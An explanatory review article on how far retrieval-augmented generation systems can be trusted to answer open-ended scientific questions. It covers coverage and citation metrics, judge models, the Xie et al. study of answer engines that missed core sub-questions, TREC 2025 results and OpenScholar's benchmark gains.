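# Can retrieval-augmented generation reliably answer open-ended scientific questions?

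## Retrieval-augmented generation and what a reliable answer requires

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Scientists use RAG systems to ask what a body of research shows, but researchers disagree about how far to trust the answers. OpenScholar, a RAG system for scientific papers, gave more helpful answers than expert annotators around 50% to 70% of the time, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Its developers still say that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (Xie, Laban and colleagues, 2024) found that three commercial answer engines missed about half of the sub-questions central to a full answer. Study results also conflict on whether retrieval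 helps at all, partly because "reliable" has several meanings and a system can do well on one but badly on another.

### How a RAG system produces an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for a model that generates text using a search over 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) takes the same basic approach but searches research papers.

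Before the system took any questions, its developers split the main text of 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and added the paper's title to each block. The system searches for these blocks, called passages, and gives them to the model. There are about 234 million of them. A small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a passage on "larval mortality" can match a question about young oysters dying even though the two share no words.

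When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system retrieves the 100 passages whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

score(question, passage) = vector(question) · vector(passage)

Older keyword methods score a passage by how often it contains the question's words and how rare those words are elsewhere (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*). OpenScholar also uses keyword search and a web search, so it can have up to a thousand candidate passages.

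Vector search is fast because the encoder processes questions and passages separately, but this also lets unhelpful passages through. A second network, the reranker, therefore processes each candidate passage together with the question and scores its relevance. OpenScholar also allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to how often other papers cite it. For questions that need several papers, the model receives the ten best passages and writes an answer with numbered citations to them. At 250 words each, these passages make about five pages of text, which is all the model receives from a collection of 45 million papers.

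A needed fact can go missing at several points. The collection may lack the paper, the right passage may rank too low to be passed to the model, or the model may receive the passage but omit the fact from its answer. The model can also write things that no passage contains, because it still draws on what it learned in training. This is sometimes useful. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. But a reader who checks the citations in such a case will not find the fact there.

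The studies compare three kinds of system. A model without retrieval, which papers often call "closed-book" or "parametric", answers only from its training. It can still list references, but general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped build OpenScholar. Conventional RAG runs the steps above once, in a fixed order, and produces one answer.

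In a search agent, the model decides what to search for. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model issues a query, condenses the results into notes, updates its list of supported findings, and then either searches again or stops and writes. The "deep research" products that several AI companies sell are search agents. Search agents and conventional RAG overlap. For example, the full version of OpenScholar drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, and runs further searches if a comment points to missing content.

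### What makes a scientific question open-ended

Much early work on RAG used questions with short factual answers, which a program can mark by checking whether the system's answer matches a stored one. That method fails for a question such as "How does ocean acidification affect oyster farming, and can hatcheries protect their stock?" The question has several parts, and the evidence is spread across papers on seawater chemistry, larval biology, field trials and hatchery practice. Two experts could write good answers with hardly a sentence in common, so there is no single correct wording to match against.

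Xie and colleagues deal with this by breaking a question into smaller ones and sorting them by the part they play. For the oyster question, the result might look like this:

- Core sub-questions: Does more acidic water hinder larvae from building shells? Does it harm oysters that have already left the hatchery? Does adding alkaline chemicals to hatchery water raise larval survival? Do oysters raised in treated water still do well once they are in the sea?
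- Background sub-questions: Why does seawater become more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide? How do hatcheries raise larvae?
- Follow-up sub-questions: What would the treatment cost a small hatchery? Would it work for mussels?

A response must address the core sub-questions to count as an answer. Background sub-questions help a reader follow the answer but are optional, and follow-up sub-questions are those a reader might ask next. Sorting sub-questions into these types involves judgement, and a farmer might well call the cost of treatment core. When five people sorted 200 sub-questions for Xie and colleagues, the average annotator matched the majority label 74.6% of the time, and only 64.3% of the time for background sub-questions. Any count of missed core sub-questions is therefore somewhat imprecise.

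Sub-questions can guide the search as well as the marking. In *Search for Coverage* (2026), a model writes ten sub-questions meant to cover the whole request, and the system uses them to run multiple searches.

### Complete, supported and consistent

One thing a reader may want from a reliable answer is that it be complete. The measure of this is coverage:

coverage = core sub-questions addressed ÷ all core sub-questions

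Researchers apply the same fraction to the retrieved passages, which shows whether a gap arose in the search or in the writing. They also count other units. A rubric item is one specific thing that a good answer should contain, usually phrased as a question to the marker, such as "Does the answer say whether treated water raises larval survival?" The medical study *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) uses must-have statements, each a fact that experts held essential to an adequate answer. Marking can be all-or-nothing or graded. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, score every rubric item from 0 (not at all covered) to 4 (completely covered), so that

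coverage = sum of the scores ÷ (4 × number of rubric items)

Four items scored 4, 2, 1 and 0 out of 4 give a coverage of 7/16, or about 44%. Long answers have an advantage because coverage gives credit for what an answer includes and deducts nothing for false statements. In tests by Yifei and colleagues, coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words.

A reader also wants the answer to be correct and its sources to support it. These can come apart, since a true sentence may carry no citation and a well-cited sentence may repeat a paper's mistake. Judging truth takes an expert, whereas judging support mainly takes a careful reading of the cited page, and much of the evidence therefore concerns support. The standard measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

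citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Nearly every statement about the world counts as needing support, even an obvious one. Recall is the share of these statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. In an example from Liu and colleagues, citations fully support all three sentences of an answer, but only three of its eight citations provide any support, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. A citation that supports part of a sentence counts toward precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. When people checked four commercial answer engines by these rules in 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was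 74.5%.

"Correctness" can include coverage as well as accuracy. Asai and colleagues base 60% of their correctness score for computer science questions on whether an answer contains the ingredients that experts listed, so the score largely measures coverage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, likewise define a correct answer as one that is accurate and covers all aspects of interest.

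Finally, an answer should be consistent: someone who asks the same question again should get the same substance. A simple test takes the sets of sources, names or findings from two runs and computes their Jaccard similarity:

overlap = items in both runs ÷ items in either run

Rewording a question can change both the passages that conventional RAG retrieves and the answer it gives. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, several wordings of the same questions from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. The passages retrieved for two wordings overlapped by 27.1% on average, where 100% means identical sets and 0% means no shared passages. Another model scored the answers 62.8 out of 100 for how far they conveyed the same information. The score rose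 to 74.2 when every wording received the same passages, so retrieval accounted for part of the variation and the model's sensitivity to phrasing for much of the rest.

Search agents' reports vary even when the prompt's wording stays fixed. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for the organizations, products, techniques and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 pages, so two reports of that size would share about 35 entities and one or two pages. The test covered only one prompt in one field, and different pages can support the same claim, so the low overlap shows that the sources changed between runs but not that the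 conclusions conflicted.

Zhai and colleagues looked for the source of this variation, using questions with checkable answers. They made one part of an agent more random at one step and kept everything else fixed. When they added randomness to the agent's first round of note-taking, two runs reached different final answers 58% of the time, compared with 28% when they added it to the third round. Early differences seem to carry forward because each later search depends on the notes so far. Randomness in the wording of search queries had about the same effect in the first round (37%) as in the third (36%).

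The oyster question shows that a system can be reliable in one of the three senses but not in another. One system might write a single paragraph on how acidic water hinders shell-building and back each sentence with a suitable paper. Its citation precision and recall are both 100%, but it covers only one of the four core sub-questions. A second system might cover all four but support its claim that treated stock thrives in the sea with a study that followed larvae only inside the hatchery. Its answer is complete but unsupported on the point a farmer most needs. A third might cover shell-building and water treatment on Monday, then shell-building and adult oysters on Tuesday, with sound citations both times. Each answer is accurate but half complete, and the farmer's decision may depend on which day the question was asked. A system can also be perfectly consistent while repeating the same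 mistake every time.

To test their scoring, Gao and colleagues deliberately produced answers that were well cited but thin. They returned the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and cited that passage, which earned almost perfect citation scores but a low correctness score. They also had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions without retrieval and attached citations afterwards. Its correctness score was 38.3, close to the 40.4 it reached with five retrieved passages, but its citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% with retrieval. Readers may not notice this difference in citation quality. Across the answer engines that Liu and colleagues checked, citation precision was lower where people found the answers more helpful (correlation −0.96). They suggest this is probably because copying closely from a web page keeps the citations accurate but makes the answer less relevant.

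### Win rates and judge models

Many studies do not score answers one at a time. They put two answers to the same question side by side, ask which is better, and report a win rate:

win rate = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

Some studies count a tie as half a win. A judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares answers, often replaces the person choosing. Judge models are cheap enough to use on thousands of answers, but they have biases of their own, such as favouring an answer because of its position, so careful researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Judge models agree fairly well with people. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human labels in 83 of 100 checks on whether a text answered a sub-question. Choosing between whole answers is harder. The best judge model that Yifei and colleagues built agreed with experts 74% of the time, while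 the experts agreed with one another 84% of the time.

A win rate also measures a system only relative to its rival. If one system always covers two of the four core sub-questions about oysters and its rival always covers one, a judge that scores only coverage will give the first system a win rate of 100%, even though it leaves half of the core sub-questions unanswered.

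## Three commercial answer engines and the core sub-questions they missed

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested three commercial answer engines, You.com, Perplexity AI and Bing Chat, and found that they missed about half of the core sub-questions. This result describes the products as they were at least two years ago. The study still matters because it separates gaps caused by the search from gaps caused by the writing, and because later researchers have run similar counts on newer systems.

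### Writing and sorting the sub-questions

The test questions came from *Researchy Questions*, for which Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024) collected about 96,000 queries that people typed into a commercial search engine between July 2021 and August 2022. They kept only queries that appeared at least 50 times in the logs, then trained classifiers to remove those with a short factual answer and those a person could answer without asking sub-questions. The remaining queries include "why is palm oil bad for the environment", "how did christianity affect the roman empire" and "are anti smoking ads effective".

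Xie and colleagues picked 200 of these by hand, choosing questions with several facets that need more than one step of reasoning. GPT-4 wrote around 20 sub-questions for each, about 4,000 in all, and sorted them into core, background and follow-up in a separate step. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to write sub-questions of each type directly, the results were less varied and agreed less well with human sorting.

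For the question "How can human activity affect the carbon cycle?", GPT-4 produced 12 core sub-questions on topics such as deforestation, fossil fuels, farming, landfill and ocean chemistry. It also produced three background sub-questions, such as how the carbon cycle works, and five follow-up sub-questions, such as which policies could reduce emissions. Two other published examples have 13 and 11 core sub-questions.

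The researchers asked each engine for an answer of about 300 words, and the answers averaged 272. With a dozen core sub-questions, that is about 23 words for each. GPT-4 then took one sub-question at a time and judged whether any part of the engine's text answered it. It did the same for passages from the web pages the engine had cited, which the researchers downloaded as a record of what the engine had retrieved.

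### What the answers and the cited pages covered

| Share of sub-questions covered | You.com | Perplexity AI | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, in the answer | 42% | 54% | 49% |
| Core, in the cited pages | 65% | 63% | 67% |
| Background, in the answer | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Background, in the cited pages | 65% | 58% | 60% |
| Follow-up, in the answer | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| Follow-up, in the cited pages | 40% | 34% | 39% |

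The three engines missed 58%, 46% and 51% of core sub-questions, an average of 52%. However, each engine covered core sub-questions more than twice as often as background ones.

Most of that preference for core sub-questions arose when the model wrote the answer rather than during the search. You.com's cited pages answered background sub-questions exactly as often as core ones, and the gap was only five to seven points for the other two engines. But when You.com's pages could answer a core sub-question, its response included that information 51% of the time, compared with about 26% for a background sub-question. The rates were 71% and 29% for Perplexity, and 63% and 22% for Bing Chat.

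### Search failures and writing failures

Each core sub-question can end in one of four ways, depending on whether the cited pages answer it and whether the engine's answer does.

| Core sub-questions | You.com | Perplexity AI | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cited pages and in the answer | 33% | 45% | 42% |
| In the cited pages but not in the answer | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| In neither | 26% | 28% | 26% |
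| In the answer but not in the cited pages | 9% | 9% | 7% |

Of 100 core sub-questions put to You.com, its answers missed 58. In 32 of those cases, a cited page held the information but the model left it out, which is a writing failure. In the other 26, no cited page held it, which is a search failure. Perplexity missed 46, with 28 search failures and 18 writing failures. Bing Chat missed 51, split almost evenly between the two types.

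Search failures and writing failures need different fixes. If You.com had written up everything its cited pages could answer, its core coverage would have risen from 42% to 74%. If its search had found everything but its model had still used about half of what it received, coverage would have reached only about 55%. For Perplexity, the same two changes would have brought coverage to 72% and 74%, respectively. These are rough upper limits, because a 300-word answer may not have room for so much.

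Search failures and writing failures are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Xie and colleagues could see only the pages that an engine cited, so if an engine retrieved a useful page but didn't cite it, the table counts a writing failure as a search failure. The opposite error can occur because the researchers downloaded the text of each cited page, while an engine may pass only an extract to its model. An apparent writing failure may then have happened before the writing stage. Answers addressed 7% to 9% of core sub-questions without any help from their cited pages, which could be due to uncited pages, what the model learned in training, or GPT-4's mistakes as a judge.

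### Checks on GPT-4's judgement

GPT-4 wrote the sub-questions, sorted them and judged whether each text answered them, so the "about half" figure depends heavily on it. It sorted them about as well as a person did. It matched the annotators' majority label 77.5% of the time, or 84.8% when the prompt included examples, compared with 74.6% for the average annotator. Each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority, so people agreed with one another somewhat less than 74.6% suggests. For example, they disagreed about whether the current level of gas reserves was core or background to the question of why natural gas prices had risen.

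Counting every background sub-question as core would not change the result much. If the carbon question's split of 12 core and 3 background sub-questions is typical, You.com's coverage would fall from 42% to about 38%.

A bigger problem is that every core sub-question counts equally, and some of them overlap. GPT-4's list for the carbon question has separate entries for deforestation, changes in land use, and planting new forests. An answer that leaves out forests could miss all three. The list also has an entry for landfill, and few readers would call an answer inadequate for skipping it. An answer that misses half of the core sub-questions has therefore not necessarily missed half of the substance. Rosset and colleagues, whose dataset comes with its own GPT-4 sub-questions, write that it is unclear how to define or measure whether a sub-question is good.

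GPT-4's 83% agreement with people on coverage also leaves room for error. If it was equally likely to misjudge covered and uncovered sub-questions, its mistakes would mostly cancel out, because coverage was close to 50%. The true average could be as low as 31% or as high as 65% if all the mistakes were in the same direction.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether coverage tracks what people prefer. They took 500 "why" and "how" questions from WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset in which people chose between two long answers to the same question. They scored each answer as follows and predicted that people would choose the one with the higher rating:

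rating = (1 × core coverage) + (0.5 × background coverage) − (1 × follow-up coverage)

An answer that covers 60% of the core, 20% of the background and 40% of the follow-up sub-questions would get a rating of 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3. One that covers 50%, 40% and 10% would get a higher rating, 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6, despite covering less of the core.

The rating matched the human preference 82% of the time, compared with 78% for core coverage alone and 71% for GPT-4 when it read both answers and chose one. The researchers found the weights by trying many combinations on 100 held-out comparisons, and they warn that other users may want different ones. A scientist might well welcome the follow-up material that these readers marked down. The result is good evidence that core coverage captures something readers value, but it provides no evidence that the answers were true.

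### Adding core sub-questions to a RAG system

If engines miss core sub-questions, an obvious remedy is to give the system a list of them. Xie and colleagues built a conventional RAG system for the same 200 questions. It searched the pages that the three engines had cited, passed the ten best passages to the model and asked for about 300 words. The baseline searched with the question alone. Four variants used core sub-questions in different ways, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the baseline's:

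- Definition only: the prompt explained what a core sub-question is and told the model to work out and cover as many as it could. It won 58.5% of comparisons.
- Sub-questions in the query: the system added the core sub-questions to the question itself, so they affected both the search and the writing. It won 66%.
- Sub-questions in retrieval: the system searched separately for the question and for each core sub-question, pooled the results, and reranked them by how well they covered the core sub-questions. The model then answered the original question from the top ten passages. It won 73.25%.
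- Separate answers: the system retrieved passages for each core sub-question, answered each one on its own, and then had the model combine the answers. It won 65.25%.

GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the retrieval variant won 293 of the 400 comparisons. The abstract reports this as a 74% win rate. Compared directly with the more elaborate method of separate answers, the retrieval variant won 57.5% of the time. One plausible reason is that condensing a dozen short answers into 300 words loses much of their content.

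Answering sub-questions separately can improve the final answer even without retrieval. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 1,000 of their questions without retrieval, and GPT-4 also scored the answers. Its direct answers averaged 82.7 out of 100, and those it assembled from separately answered sub-questions averaged 88.3.

The 73.25% win rate has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 judged the answers by choosing directly between them, a method that had agreed with people only 71% of the time. Xie and colleagues knew this, but their own rating method would have favoured systems built around core sub-questions. Second, a win rate doesn't measure how many more core sub-questions the better answers addressed.

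Later work mostly supports searching for coverage. *Search for Coverage* trained an encoder on sub-questions from the Researchy Questions dataset to rank documents higher when they answer more of the sub-questions. The documents it retrieved covered key facts 10% better than those from strong conventional encoders. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that splitting questions and then reranking the passages gave the largest gains among four setups. It also found that splitting an already precise question can add noise.

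In *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026), splitting queries that combined several conditions made the search worse. For queries with four or more conditions, splitting them and merging the results lowered one encoder's average ranking score from 68.2 to 63.9 out of 100 and another's from 70.1 to 67.8. This is probably because a document that meets all of the conditions is easy to lose when each search looks for only one. Open-ended questions are different because one page can cover deforestation and another ocean chemistry.

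Better retrieval helps only if the model uses what it receives. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) tested this in *Decompose, Estimate, Select* by holding the model fixed and changing only the documents. Their system writes ten sub-questions and predicts which documents answer each one. It then picks documents one at a time, always taking the one that answers the most remaining sub-questions. On 56 questions, the share of key facts found in the ten chosen documents rose from 74.4% with an ordinary encoder to 77.0%. A selector that already knew which document held which fact reached 85.8%.

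Even that last selector's near-perfect choice of documents did not improve the answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, conveyed no more of the key facts from those documents than from the ones the system chose itself. Asking it for 18 sentences instead of 12 did not help either. It did better when asked to read its first answer, name the documents it had underused, and write again. Over two rounds, the share of vital facts that it fully stated rose by 8.6 percentage points. A larger model might use more of the documents it receives, but the pattern resembles You.com's, where better search would have achieved little without better writing.

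*Beyond Relevance* (2026) finds, more encouragingly, that the number of facts in the retrieved documents predicts the number in the answer, and does so better than the documents' relevance does. The two findings are compatible, since broader retrieval tends to go with broader answers even though a given model can reach a point where more evidence no longer broadens its answer.

### Coverage in systems from 2025 and 2026

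The closest repeat on newer systems comes from TREC, a long-running evaluation, supported by the US standards agency NIST, in which research groups test their systems on shared tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes requests of two or three sentences, such as one about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. Answers could be up to 400 words long. GPT-4.1 models drafted a list of sub-topics for each request, nine in the sport example, and people checked the lists.

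NIST assessors manually scored 20 submissions on 22 requests. They counted a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully stated at least one key fact belonging to it. The best submission covered 70% of sub-topics, the median was 54% and the worst covered 16%. The assessors also counted vital facts, which a good answer must contain. The best submission fully stated 39% of these and the median was 25%. Sub-topic coverage is higher because a single fact is enough to cover a sub-topic that may have several.

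The best TREC score is well above Perplexity's 54%, but the difference is weak evidence of progress because TREC allowed longer answers, counted broader units, and named many of the sub-topics in its requests. Coverage was still incomplete with newer models and human judges, as a typical TREC submission missed nearly half of the sub-topics.

TREC also offers a check on judge models. When GPT-4.1 scored the same 20 submissions against the same facts, it gave every one higher sub-topic coverage than human assessors did, by 12 percentage points on average. The submission that people ranked second rose from 65% to 80%, overtaking their first choice, which rose from 70% to 76%. Xie and colleagues used a different model and prompt, so this result can't be used to correct their figures directly. But it suggests that if GPT-4 erred mainly in one direction, its scores were probably too high, and the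 engines missed more than half of the core sub-questions.

Search agents can do better when their reports have no length limit. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) tested several systems at their default settings on 1,000 queries from Researchy Questions. They had a model extract key points from the pages that people clicked on after each search, then counted how many of those points each report included. Their checklist is therefore based on pages that searchers chose to open, whereas Xie's team relied on questions that GPT-4 generated.

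Perplexity's commercial deep research product included 72.5% of the key points, the open-source agent GPT-Researcher included 60.6%, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4 search preview included 40.0%. Reports contradicted fewer than 2% of the key points. Coverage was the hardest part of the task, since even the best systems scored much higher for clarity and insight.

High coverage did not bring reliable citations. Perplexity scored 55.7 out of 100 for how well the cited pages supported its claims, with half credit for partial support, while GPT-Researcher scored 89.1. Some of the gap arose because commercial systems cited pages that the researchers could not fully download, or attached a citation to a whole section instead of a claim. Seven of the paper's authors also chose between pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them. Their choices agreed substantially with the key-point scores,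 at 0.72 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this was the lowest agreement among the five measures they checked.

Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, object that the method used by Xie and colleagues is coarse. It checks only whether at least one retrieved passage answers a sub-question, so a search that finds one useful passage among ten scores the same as a search that finds ten. Their alternative splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into single claims. It reports the share of sub-questions that the answer fully addresses, the share of claims that help to address them, and the share of claims that the retrieved passages support. Padding an answer can raise the first number but will usually lower the second. In tests on eight datasets, these scores agreed with human judgements better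 than four existing measures did.

### From common web questions to scientific ones

Some of the 200 questions were scientific, including the one on the carbon cycle and another on why starving people catch infections more easily. But Rosset and colleagues selected questions in ways that made research questions less likely to be included. They removed health, medical and technical queries, although the starvation question evidently remained, and they kept only questions that had been searched at least 50 times in the same wording. Many people search for why palm oil is bad for the environment, but very few search for whether adding alkaline chemicals to hatchery water protects young oysters once they reach the sea. Common questions have many web pages that answer them directly, so the engines may well have had an easier search than they would with a scientist's questions.

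The 300-word limit, however, probably lowered the engines' coverage, since longer answers tend to cover more. It allowed 23 words per core sub-question, which is little even for a simple point, and a scientist would rarely limit a review of the evidence to 300 words. The 50% figure is best read as the share of core sub-questions that three engines covered in a short answer.

The sub-questions are harder to apply to science. GPT-4 wrote them from the question alone, so they depend on its existing knowledge. Rosset and colleagues describe "pivotal facts", surprising information that changes an answer but that nobody finds without asking the right sub-question. Their example is that enforcing the death penalty in the United States costs millions more than life imprisonment, which alters the economic argument for it. In science, the equivalent might be a failed replication or a flaw in a standard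 assay. A specialist would include a sub-question about it, but a model working from general knowledge may not, in which case an answer could omit the fact without losing marks.

The engines also seemed to favour points that many sources repeat. Xie and colleagues measured what share of the retrieved passages covered each core sub-question, then compared the sub-questions that the answer included with those it missed. The share was higher for the included sub-questions, by 53 percentage points for Perplexity, 39 for Bing Chat and 11 for You.com. The researchers treat a large difference as a strength because it means the engine puts widely supported material first. That is sensible for common web questions, but the decisive result on a research question may appear in only one paper.

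## OpenScholar compared with models without retrieval and with experts

The strongest published case for retrieval in science is OpenScholar, which searches research papers instead of the general web. Asai and colleagues released the study as a preprint in November 2024 and published it in Nature in February 2026. According to the Nature abstract, reprinted in Price (2026, *Journal Article*), OpenScholar raised the correctness of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 12%, and experts preferred the resulting answers to expert-written ones 70% of the time. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations.

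The study provides convincing evidence that retrieval nearly eliminates invented references and that experts often prefer OpenScholar's answers to ones their peers spent an hour writing. Its evidence on completeness is less convincing because the correctness score also rewards citations and quoted excerpts, and later tests suggest that these account for much of the gain.

### Searching, drafting and checking

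Besides the 100 passages from its own collection, OpenScholar gathers candidates from two other sources. The model turns the question into keywords, searches the Semantic Scholar index, and takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. A web search limited to academic sites supplies up to ten more papers. If a paper is not open access, the system gets only its abstract.

The model's comments on its draft can address organization as well as missing content. In one example from Asai and colleagues, the model comments that the draft covers results from only one kind of task and should include others. It then searches for the missing results and uses the passages it finds in the next draft. After working through the comments one at a time, the model checks whether each statement that needs a citation has one that supports it, and adds citations where they are missing. Because it adds these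 citations after writing the statements, the cited sources may not be where the claims came from.

Revision usually improves the answer. But when the researchers had a model compare first drafts with final ones, it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

The system can run on different models. OpenScholar-GPT-4o uses GPT-4o without further training. OpenScholar-8B uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on about 130,000 examples, including drafts and comments that a larger model produced with the same system. An answer costs about 1 or 5 cents, depending on the version, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

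### The questions and the scoring

Asai and colleagues built their own benchmark, ScholarQABench. It has 2,967 expert-written questions, but 2,759 of them, in biomedicine and neuroscience, come with no model answer or rubric, so the researchers could score only the citations. The correctness results for questions that need several papers come from 100 computer science questions. The comparison with experts uses another 108 questions in computer science, biomedicine and physics. The benchmark also includes three older datasets whose questions can be answered from a single paper.

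People with PhDs wrote the 100 computer science questions. For each one, other annotators spent about 40 minutes searching the literature and listed what a good answer should contain. One such rubric item might be that the answer should briefly define two types of model and explain how they differ. The average question has 4.4 items, which the annotators sorted into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". A judge model scores each item from 0 to 1, and must-have items count double. The final score also includes general criteria, which cover length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources:

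score = 0.6 × rubric coverage + 0.4 × general score

Suppose an answer scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on three must-have items and 1 on a nice-to-have item. Its rubric coverage is (2 × 1.5 + 1) ÷ 7, or 57%. If its general score is 90%, its total is 70%. If the same content had no citations or excerpts and its general score were 45%, its total would be 52%.

The general criteria also make the scoring look more consistent than it is. For ten questions, two annotators each wrote a rubric, and the researchers used both to score answers from four AI services. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it fell to 0.60 without the general criteria, which are the same in both rubrics. Experts therefore agreed only moderately on what an answer to the same question must contain.

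### Scores with and without retrieval

The preprint reports correctness on the 100 computer science questions for three models. For conventional RAG, the passages came from OpenScholar's collection.

| Correctness out of 100 | Without retrieval | Conventional RAG | Full OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |

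Every model improved with conventional RAG and improved again with the rest of the system. For GPT-4o, these gains were 7.4 and 5.3 points. For the 8B model, the second gain also includes the effect of the extra training.

The "12%" in the abstract is GPT-4o's gain of 12.7 points, a 28% improvement over its starting score. The Nature abstract also reports that OpenScholar-8B outperformed GPT-4o without retrieval by 6.1% and PaperQA2, a rival search agent, by 5.5%. The preprint's abstract gave these leads as 5% and 7%, but the Nature figures match the point differences in the preprint's results.

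Removing the reranker, which chooses the passages, hurt OpenScholar-GPT-4o most. Its score fell from 57.7 to 52.4, no better than conventional RAG. Removing the self-written comments lowered the score to 55.1, and removing the citation check lowered it to 55.6. The comments made almost no difference to OpenScholar-8B, which scored 51.3 with them and 51.1 without them. The original Llama 8B improved when it received ten passages instead of five but got worse with more than ten, while the specially trained version could use up to 20.

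The full system scored higher than conventional RAG with GPT-4o but lower with Llama 70B. On the 108 questions with expert answers, a judge model rated organization, relevance and coverage out of 5. Conventional RAG raised Llama 70B's average from 3.82 to 4.24, while the full system raised it only to 4.03. Conventional RAG barely changed GPT-4o's average (4.01 to 4.03), but the full system raised it to 4.51.

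Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score on one dataset, QASA, which contains detailed questions about individual AI papers that the system has to find itself. GPT-4o scored 21.2 without retrieval, 18.3 with conventional RAG and 18.7 with the full system. Both Llama models improved, with the 8B model scoring 14.3, 18.6 and 23.0 in the same three conditions. Passages from the wrong papers may have made GPT-4o's answers worse, but the scoring method makes it hard to tell. It measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score badly. Asai and colleagues note that such measures agree poorly with human judgement of long answers.

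### How much of the gain is content

Asai and colleagues did not report rubric coverage separately from the general criteria. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution*, when they scored Scholar QA, a newer Ai2 system, on the same 100 questions. They also rescored OpenScholar-GPT-4o and got a total of 53.5 instead of 57.7, a difference they attribute to variation between runs of the judge model.

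| Score out of 100 | Rubric coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval | 48.8 | 47.3 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Scholar QA | 52.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without retrieval | 61.5 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Scholar QA | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 without retrieval | 63.2 | 56.2 |

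Retrieval raised the total score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 points, even though the answers covered less of what the experts had asked for. It raised the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total by almost 15 points but its coverage by only about 2. OpenScholar-GPT-4o covered barely more of the rubrics than Llama 3.1 8B did without retrieval.

Singh and colleagues did not include GPT-4o without retrieval, so their results don't directly show how much OpenScholar improved GPT-4o's rubric coverage. The improvement can be estimated roughly, because a system's general score can be calculated from its total score and rubric coverage. The general score is about 60 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and between 35 and 48 for the eight models tested without retrieval. If GPT-4o without retrieval fell in the same range, the general criteria would account for between 5 and 10 points of GPT-4o's 12.7-point gain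 with OpenScholar, and better content would account for the rest.

Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lacuna*, tested the effect of the references more directly. When they removed only the references at the end of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's published answers to the 42 questions about machine learning and AI, the average score fell from 67.2 to 58.9. Weiss and colleagues built a competing system and so have an interest in the result, but their own system's score fell further under the same treatment, from 69.4 to 57.2.

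Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the score emphasizes citations and excerpts, so systems without them tend to do badly even when they do well on everything else. They also say that they chose the weights by judgement. Rewarding sources is reasonable because scientists can check an answer that has them. But a 12.7-point gain on this score doesn't mean that the answers covered 12.7 percentage points more of the required content.

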